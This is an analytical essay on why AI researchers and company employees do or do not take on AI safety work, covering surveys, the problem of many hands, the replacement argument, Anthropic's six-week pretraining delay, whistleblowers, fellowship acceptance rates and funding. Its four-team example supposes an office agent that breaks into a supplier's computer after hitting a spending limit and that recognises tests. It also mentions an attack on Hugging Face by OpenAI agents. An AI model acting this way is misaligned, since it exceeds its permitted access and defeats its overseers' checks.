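The 2023 survey found a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an advanced AI to do what people really want. Most respondents called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and most thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time. An important, hard problem can still be a poor choice for this year's research if the systems that would make it dangerous don't exist yet and early solutions might not fit them. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

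Researchers now have less reason to wait on the grounds that the risk is distant. Members of the 2026 expert panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the preceding nine months, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The share of papers about safety has grown as AI has improved, as one would expect if the risk's distance had been holding researchers back. But more money or easier access to models worth studying could also explain the growth.

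Field suspects that much of the doubt comes from not knowing the arguments. One such argument is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of his respondents knew the term fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it, so experts who haven't come across the idea may be rejecting an argument they don't know. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

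These differences don't show that learning the concepts would change minds. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and Field recruited some safety researchers from a fellowship on the subject, who would already know the terms and hold the views. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field had participants read one of four short texts about AI, three of which were warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change minds, but most campaigns can't get a busy professor to read even that much.

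### Interests, careers and money

Many researchers came to AI for reasons unconnected with its dangers. Phillip Isola of MIT, who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he wanted to understand intelligence scientifically, and he was excited about using AI to discover drugs. The London respondents wanted more government money for AI in healthcare and education. A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and expects her own work to help cancer patients has not overlooked anything by continuing that work. She may also be much better at it than she would be at alignment research.

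Career concerns probably influence which safety research people do more than whether they do any. Conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, so researchers who need publications have less reason to avoid the subject. But few of those papers cover some topics close to the original worry. The LessWrong count found only nine on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad, and five on models that researchers deliberately build with dangerous tendencies to study them. A doctoral student who needs three conference papers has good reason to choose interpretability instead. Full-time safety posts are also scarce, although a tenured professor doesn't need one.

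Lack of dedicated funding explains less than one might expect. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or about one in six. The count misses roughly 10% of connections, its compilers estimate, far too few to reverse the pattern. Researchers can evidently do safety work on ordinary university or company money, but those who need a specialist funder have little choice. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, appears in the papers' acknowledgements 120 times, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears 10 times.

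### Capabilities work as safety work

Some researchers would reject the division between safety research and other AI research. A model that understands instructions better is less likely to misread them, and nobody can study the failures of a system that doesn't exist. The 2023 survey's definition of safety research accounted for this overlap by counting only work that reduces risk beyond the effect of making systems more capable.

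Safety research does overlap with commercial AI work. Alignment training, the second-largest topic in the LessWrong count with 457 papers, includes methods that companies also use to make chatbots more helpful and easier to sell. This makes the argument convenient, since almost any researcher can use it to describe her existing work as a contribution to safety. It is more persuasive when the work would reduce the danger even if AI stopped improving, or when she chose it over work that would have advanced AI faster. Neither is true of a better chatbot that only makes the next one arrive sooner.

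Fewer researchers seem to think safety is entirely somebody else's job. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Two-thirds of the London respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society for how people use it. Nearly a quarter of the written answers were about people misusing AI, overusing it or trusting it blindly. A researcher who sees the danger there will look to laws and schools for a remedy, and may see no experiment she could run to help.

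None of the pause letter's signatories who were interviewed would leave AI entirely to the free market, and most wanted some kind of regulation. A computer scientist has no power to regulate Microsoft, so asking the government to do it is a reasonable use of her authority, but her contribution then depends on whether the government listens. Someone who cares about the outcome would presumably ask more than once, and a person can sign a letter and never mention the subject again.

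### Are most of them being inconsistent?

Most researchers appear to be doing roughly what their beliefs imply. The typical survey respondent in 2023 thought advanced AI would probably turn out well, saw a small chance of disaster, and expected decades of warning. The same respondent wanted society to put more effort into safety, but a researcher can want that without changing fields, just as a surgeon can want more spending on vaccines without retraining as an immunologist. Few would expect everyone in a field to work on one danger, and by 2026 about one paper in twelve was about this one.

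People in other professions do not usually treat a 5% chance of killing everyone as small. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance would be reason enough not to build the technology. A civil engineer who thought a bridge had a 5% chance of collapse would not keep working on other parts of it because a colleague was looking into the danger. The comparison is unfair to a researcher who studies medical images and does not help build the most powerful AI systems. It applies much better to someone whose work makes those systems more capable and who means the 5% literally.

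The one in ten researchers who gave a probability of at least 25% are the hardest to defend. Some of them no doubt work on safety already, and others may think they can't help. A survey that asked for both a probability and a description of the respondent's current project could show how many fit neither group. It could also ask what would make them switch, since a researcher waiting for better evidence needs something different from one waiting for a grant.

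## Who takes responsibility inside AI companies

Some people who build the most powerful AI systems are more worried than the typical AI researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies were more concerned than junior ones. Nolan (2026) reported both remarks in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

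These AI company employees believe in the danger and know how to work on it, so most of the obstacles that stop Ruth, the bookkeeper, don't apply to them. Yet their employers are building the AI they fear. The explanation lies partly in how companies divide up technical work and partly in an argument their leaders make about rivals.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, by whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. People often blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, but he rejected both answers because the person in charge may have known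 little about the matter, and collective blame treats a reluctant clerk like the official who pushed the policy through.

Diffusion of responsibility can play a part here, but the problem differs from the bystander effect. The students in the seizure experiment had not caused the seizure, whereas employees of an AI company together build the model that could cause harm. Most people think the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to help, so a contributor has less excuse than a bystander. Each contributor's responsibility is also harder to determine. Anyone who heard the seizure could have reported it, but an investigator with access to every email in a company might still struggle to say how much of a disaster was due to one engineer.

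### What engineers have told interviewers

The best interview studies are a few years old, and none was about extinction. For a 2023 article on accountability in the "AI supply chain", David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their responsibility or beyond their power to address. Many saw such work as a job for the previous or next person in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) attributes this to modularity, which means building a system from parts that different people make separately. Modularity lets engineers use a component without knowing how it works inside, and take responsibility only for their own component while ignoring what happens elsewhere.

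Other engineers saw a problem as theirs but couldn't fix it. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and three colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Some engineers could not risk losing their jobs, and others worked for organisations with no incentive to listen. Widder and his colleagues concluded that training engineers to spot ethical issues would achieve little unless they also gained the collective power to resolve them. People who answer a survey about ethical concerns probably have more of them than their colleagues do, so the study can't show how common this frustration is.

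Even people whose job is to prevent harm can lack influence. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Employers also tended to judge these workers by ordinary business measures, which suited their work badly because preventing harm brings in no revenue.

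Developers can also pass responsibility to customers. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers said they were committed to preventing harm but left the main responsibility with their users. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, did feel directly responsible for some users' well-being, but an engineer whose work might contribute to human extinction has no particular patient to feel responsible for.

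More recent work focuses less on engineers' attitudes than on how gaps in responsibility arise. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes failures hard to trace and each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that prevent accountability into nine categories. They include splitting a responsibility between several roles or levels of management, and treating AI as inevitable or too complex to govern.

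### One model and four teams

Suppose that a company trains an AI agent to do office work, and a shipping firm buys it.

| Team | What it does | Why it can say the risk belongs to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects records of completed tasks, including some in which a worker got round a rule | The training team decides what the model learns from them |
| Training | Rewards the model for finishing tasks, without checking every method it uses | The safety team exists to catch bad behaviour |
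| Safety | Finds that the model behaves well in tests, but often seems to know that it is in one | Executives read the report and decide on the release |
| Deployer | Gives the model access to the shipping firm's email and payments | The developer tested the model and sold it as safe |

A few months later the agent reaches a spending limit, breaks into a supplier's computer and finishes the task. All the excuses in the table are partly true. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from how different parties' work interacts, and may not appear until somebody uses the system. Companies also don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, so the shipping firm may never have heard that the model could recognise a test.

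Thompson's approach still assigns a good deal of responsibility to a training manager who knew that the model was finding shortcuts and could have changed the rewards, but very little to the clerk who collected the records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly recommends that regulators allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

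Having four teams check the model adds much less safety if each relaxes because the others are also looking. If each team independently has a 30% chance of missing the problem, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If relaxing raises each team's chance to 70%, all four will miss it 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The true figure would probably be higher in both cases, because a flaw that one team can't see may be hard for the others to see too.

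### Whether a safety team excuses everyone else

There is a good case for giving the problem to specialists, because they know more about it and outsiders know whom to ask. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson himself proposed creating additional oversight bodies and assigning conflicting duties to different bodies. One reason to separate duties is that a manager whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor judge of whether to postpone it.

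A company may make a team responsible for safety without giving it enough authority to do the job. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left within a year, and OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". While the team existed, an engineer elsewhere in the company could reasonably have believed that somebody was taking care of the problem.

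A team like this can also be frank without changing much. In the post that gave his estimate, Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. An alignment team can establish that and tell the company, but the executives decide what to build in the meantime.

A safety team is therefore less likely to make everyone else feel excused from responsibility if it can delay a release and if other managers face consequences when it finds a problem. Outsiders with access could also help. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee and whose role includes reporting incidents. In November 2026, it also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to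 January* (Rojas, 2026). An engineer who has spent six months on alignment will find it harder to see it as another department's job.

### "If we stop, someone less careful will do it"

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. All three companies then built much more capable models. They broke no promise, because the statement included nothing about stopping or about who should do what. But most people who thought their product might kill everyone would feel they should explain why they were still building it.

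The usual explanation is the replacement argument: if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would take its place. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, adds a more hopeful version, the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and customers, so rivals copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

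Suppose four companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligent system. The careful one would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the system first, and each of the others 20%, so the overall risk is 17.5%. If the careful company quits and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20%, so it does some good by staying. If its example and published methods also reduce its rivals' risk to 18%, the overall risk falls to 16%.

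But suppose that competition from the careful company makes everyone hurry. If its departure gave the other three enough extra time to bring their risk down to 15%, the world would be safer without it. The replacement argument therefore holds only under certain conditions:

- Rivals would build the system anyway, about as soon.
- The company really is safer than they are, by enough to matter.
- Its presence does not speed up the race by more than its care makes up for.
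- It could not do more good by stopping, for instance by making an agreement between companies or governments more likely.

Rivals would probably go on building if Anthropic stopped. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic is safer, and people inside a company are badly placed to judge. People at every company can believe that theirs is the careful one, and they can't all be right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company with so much to gain from the argument should expect outsiders to check it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

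Amodei concedes part of the objection about speed, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so copying them isn't worth the extra speed. He also points out that Amodei accepts a company can set an example from second place. The argument depends most on whether the safety gains outweigh the extra speed, which is also the hardest part to check because nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals or how much safer it makes them.

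Even a sound replacement argument wouldn't remove responsibility. Thompson considered officials who said that somebody else would have done the same in their place, and thought they were still responsible because they were the ones who did it. Courts don't usually accept the argument either, so it probably wouldn't help a company sued over a disaster that a competitor was about to cause. Amodei himself wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault".

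A company that says it can't stop because the others won't should be working hard to get all the companies to stop together. Amodei has called for coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China. He wants the industry to slow down, but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

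The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that a six-week delay to one Anthropic training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

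Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up and Lifland is describing how much time everyone else gains. Gaining time was also only one of the aims. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal or better aligned, Lifland's estimate doesn't include that improvement.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it kept doing so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects the full automation of that research to be delayed by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), also using the AI Futures Project's model, found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is about a tenth of the shorter delay Amodei had in mind in September, when he wrote that an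 extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The delay tests only the crudest form of the replacement argument, that a company must race or be replaced. If that were true, Anthropic could not voluntarily give up six weeks, and it evidently thinks it can. So companies have options between racing at full speed and quitting. The delay doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped altogether, since it never came close to stopping. The two or three days show that postponing a training run has little effect if the rest of the research continues, but they don't prove that slowing down alone is useless. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

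### Employees who objected

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares and later founded the AI Futures Project.

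In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed. In 2025 California passed a law that protects employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped, though many other people also campaigned for the law.

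Two years later, speaking up had become much easier, at least in a group. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 of these came from OpenAI employees. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge, which is what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm provided.

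The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so an ordinary employee risked little by joining them. Signing also changed little about the work. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. This was consistent with the statement, in which employees asked for a way to slow down later and left the government to arrange it. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing one themselves without waiting.

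Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced his bill for a pause later that month, agreed with him.

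Amodei published his first essay on pacing within a week of the resignation, but he gave other reasons for it: AI progress had accelerated since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He had also signed the July statement, so Coxon may have affected the timing more than the content. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan thought this case was different because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Their support made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee, which is a reason to stay. An engineer who leaves quietly gives up that influence, and the company can replace her with someone less worried.

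About three weeks later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported.

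Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, everyone had to guess what was allowed. A safety researcher's job may require her to share a worrying result with an outside expert, but if she isn't sure whether she would be fired for it, she has a good reason to leave it to a colleague.

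## People who want to help: careers, training places and donations

In 2021 a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but "couldn't find where to start", according to BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that grew out of the reading groups they set up. BlueDot has now trained more than 10,000 people, and people who want to work in the field today can join a course within weeks. Finding a job afterwards is much harder, so a lack of openings may hold them back more than a lack of will.

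### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. He listed about 115 organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety.

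Readers pointed out errors in both directions. McAleese listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member counted about 18. He listed 25 at a Cambridge research centre, where a researcher thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant. His method also misses academics who study safety outside safety organisations. His figures for AI companies are probably now too low as well. He listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, and in November 2026 the company moved more than 100 people to projects such as alignment.

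Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot Impact, said in an interview it published in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" worked full time on making AI go well. The figure is rough and may cover more kinds of work than McAleese's, so the field has not necessarily doubled in a year.

BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* argues that the workforce needs to reach 100,000 by 2030. McAleese's two estimates imply growth of about 40% a year. If the field has 2,500 people now and keeps growing at that rate, it will have fewer than 10,000 by the end of 2030.

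### From an introductory course to a job

BlueDot Impact had 400 participants on its first AI safety course in 2022, and trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. A course takes 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan thinks work in the whole field. Either many of these roles are outside AI safety, which is possible because BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, or the 25% applies to only some of its courses.

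An older follow-up by the organisers of the 2022 alignment course gives a better idea of what a course changes. They found that 123 of its roughly 330 participants, or 37%, were working more or less full time on AI safety. Eighteen had already been doing so when the course began, and the organisers estimated that 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without it. By that estimate, the course was decisive for about 6% of participants, which is still a good result for a course that cost £440 per student.

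After a course, many people apply for a research fellowship. One of the best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months and pays their living costs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126, or 5.7%, received offers. A language model screened the applications and graded those that passed. About 1,400 people had been eliminated before the mentors chose among the rest. In the summer of 2022, the programme accepted a third of applicants.

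Demand is still rising. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 1,296 completed applications for the previous round, so the summer total was about 70% higher. Many people apply again after a rejection. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), 569 of the summer applicants, about a quarter, had applied before.

Figures for ordinary jobs are mostly anecdotal. *Prometheus's Shortform* reports that rejection emails from AI safety organisations usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications per post. A well-qualified applicant has a better chance than one in 400, because many of the others will be unsuitable. Recruiters say that an advertisement for a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements.

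Most people who get a fellowship stay in the field. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first group in its fellowship joined the company full time. Whether a job at an AI company reduces the danger depends on the replacement argument, but these people have at least acted on their concern. Some would have found safety work anyway, since the fellowships choose the most promising applicants.

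The next table follows 1,000 people who sign up for an introductory course and want to become researchers. It assumes everyone offered a fellowship accepts.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up for a course | | 1,000 | |
| Finish it | 60% | 600 | Assumption |
| Apply for a fellowship | 25% | 150 | Assumption |
| Receive an offer | 5.7% | 9 | MATS, reporting on itself |
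| Work in the field afterwards | 75% | 6 | MATS, reporting on itself |

Six in 1,000 is too low, because people can apply to several programmes and some find jobs without a fellowship. If each of the 150 applied to five programmes with the same acceptance rate, and the decisions were independent, 38 would receive at least one offer (1 − 0.943⁵ is about 25%) and 29 would enter the field. In practice several programmes pick the same strong candidates, so the number entering the field should be between 6 and 29.

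If every applicant got a place and 75% still stayed, 112 people would end up in the field. The lack of places therefore matters a great deal to applicants but much less to the public as a whole. The 2,203 people who applied to MATS came from many countries, but even if all of them were American, they would be only about one in 90,000 of the American adults who are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. More people might apply if they had a better chance of getting a place, but probably not 90,000 times as many.

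Applying also takes a lot of unpaid time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes its writer's unsuccessful MATS application, which took 22 hours, including a work test. The general application alone took four hours. If everyone MATS turned down in summer 2026 also spent four hours, they spent more than 8,000 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work.

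*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post by the staff of another programme, argues that applying can still be worthwhile, depending on how people value their time. Someone who enjoys filling in applications at the weekend might price an hour at £5. Twenty hours would then cost £100, and at a 3.5% chance of success the place would have to be worth about £2,900 to justify applying. Someone who hates it might price an hour at £200, and would need the place to be worth about £114,000.

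### Too few people or too few places

BlueDot's leaders think the field mainly lacks people, but others have argued that it already turns away people it could use. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn wrote that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organisations could not grow fast enough to absorb it. He had recently started his own organisation, Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased.

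Employers who say they can't find the people they need and beginners who say nobody will take them can both be right, because beginners need senior researchers to supervise them. Suppose a field has 1,000 capable beginners and 60 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise five people. It has room for 300 beginners and rejects the other 700. Another 100 beginners would only add 100 rejections, whereas five more senior researchers would create 25 places.

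The real ratio can be tighter than that. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. At that ratio, it would need around 1,800 mentors to take all 2,203 applicants, which is nearly as many people as work in the field. But a shortage of willing mentors can't be the whole explanation, because MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to be mentors in the winter of 2026. It must have thought most of them unsuitable, or lacked the money or staff for a larger programme.

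*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that research managers and executives are also hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. It adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

The training programmes have probably made this imbalance worse. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while programmes for managers, organisers and other non-researchers had room for around 300. Even if some of these people attend two fellowships or already have a job, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ so many new researchers every year. MATS has started to adjust by adding a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field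 grow.

Experienced people from other professions also struggle to get into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, operations and similar work. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Employers often want both long experience and detailed knowledge of the field, a combination few people have had time to acquire.

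A dispute over jobs at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, shows how badly employers and applicants can misunderstand each other. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) wrote that the foundation had too few people to investigate grants, and that millions of dollars would go unspent for another year because it was one employee short. A new grantmaker could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. The foundation had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

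The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he knew many bright young people who wanted such jobs. He described a pattern in which organisations beg for help, thousands of clever people work hard on their applications, and the organisations reject them all. He had therefore stopped urging his friends to apply. A colleague of lukeprog's had earlier seemed to say that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. lukeprog disagreed, naming four people hired during or soon after their studies, and another reader answered that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. According to what appeared to be the foundation's rejection email, which a commenter posted in June, more than 1,500 people had applied.

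The foundation could have received 1,500 applications and still had too few good ones. lukeprog said it would rather leave a post empty than hire below its standard, because managers' time is scarce too. That makes sense if a poor grantmaker would do harm. One commenter thought the foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Leaving a post empty makes less sense if a slightly weaker candidate would only make slightly worse grants, because the money would otherwise go unspent. Several commenters suggested lowering the standard or starting people on small grants to see how they did.

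Alexander's decision to stop recruiting his friends shows an effect of rejecting applicants that employers may overlook. If an employer appeals for help and then rejects almost everyone who responds, fewer people will believe the next appeal.

### What a rejected applicant can do

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reviews rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Its author, who has received a fair number of them, divides unsuccessful applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people in the wrong track and people who are unlikely ever to fit. Most organisations send all four groups the same letter. Almost every letter advises applicants to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions of its letter. It puts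 near misses on a waiting list and invites overqualified applicants to teach.

The same post lists things people can do without anyone's permission: enter a weekend research competition, study published course materials, join or start a local group, respond to a government consultation, and write about the subject in public. Public work also gives the next selection committee something to judge. BlueDot Impact gives grants to people who are changing careers.

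Some people would do better to apply for jobs outside research. Ruth, the bookkeeper, has no chance of a research fellowship, but safety organisations often hire finance staff with no background in AI. If several other bookkeepers would do the job equally well, though, her taking it would make little difference to the risk.

### Donations

In 2006 the investor Peter Thiel offered $100,000 in matching funds for a Singularity Institute fundraising drive. A supporter who gave $1,000 contributed 1% of the amount needed from other donors to receive the full match. In 2009, donating to the institute was the only thing one participant in the LessWrong thread on public opinion could think of that an average person might do about AI.

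lukeprog expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion in AI grants during 2026 from a single source, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of that. The foundation probably accounts for well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and industry's joint contribution looks tiny beside it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared just over $5 million, although AI companies spend far more on their own safety teams.

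Nobody seems to have published the share of funding that comes from small donors, but it must be modest. If 1% of the American adults who are concerned about human survival each gave $50, they would raise nearly $100 million. That would be a far larger response than any AI campaign has had, but the total would be only a tenth of what Good Ventures planned to give.

Particular groups can be short of money even when the field as a whole has plenty, though a worried person with $50 could reasonably conclude that the field doesn't need it. Alexander said he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. lukeprog answered that some organisations were deliberately looking for other donors because money from elsewhere was harder to find, some were waiting for the foundation's staff to examine their requests, and some did not meet its standard for extra funding.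 The first two groups could make good use of a small donation without waiting for an investigation.

Small donors can also pay for things that a large foundation avoids. When one funder supplies most of the money, a group that it considers too controversial or too hard to assess may be unable to find money elsewhere. Protest groups and critics of the AI companies, or of the funder itself, are obvious examples. This will matter more if the next wave of donations comes from people who became rich at AI companies, some of whom may be reluctant to pay for campaigns to stop those companies' work. Ruth's $50 will not change how much the field spends, but a thousand people giving the same amount could pay for an organiser whom no foundation would fund.

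More money does not automatically produce more work. In a comment on lukeprog's post, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from McAleese's figures and estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field, which seemed enough to him. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the field was larger than he thought and that much of the job was now finding founders and helping them start new organisations. If that approach works, each additional grantmaker creates openings for other people. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, doubted that anyone had shown that it works, and said he would want much more evidence before taking such a job.

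### What contributors say moved them

People who contribute to AI safety often say that a person or a course led them to it. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied many of the field's staff. Surveys of the movement tend to find that personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were among the most common ways into the movement. Milos Borenovic, who stepped down as a chief executive to work on AI safety, said in BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety* that BlueDot's courses were his way into the field. He had also been a volunteer mountain rescuer for twenty years, so he was not a typical bystander before he took a course.

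MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni about how the fellowship had helped them and received 123 responses, though it warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional contacts and a mentor's reference together received 75. People can learn skills at home from free materials but can't get a reference that way, which helps to explain why they keep applying to programmes that reject 19 in 20 applicants.

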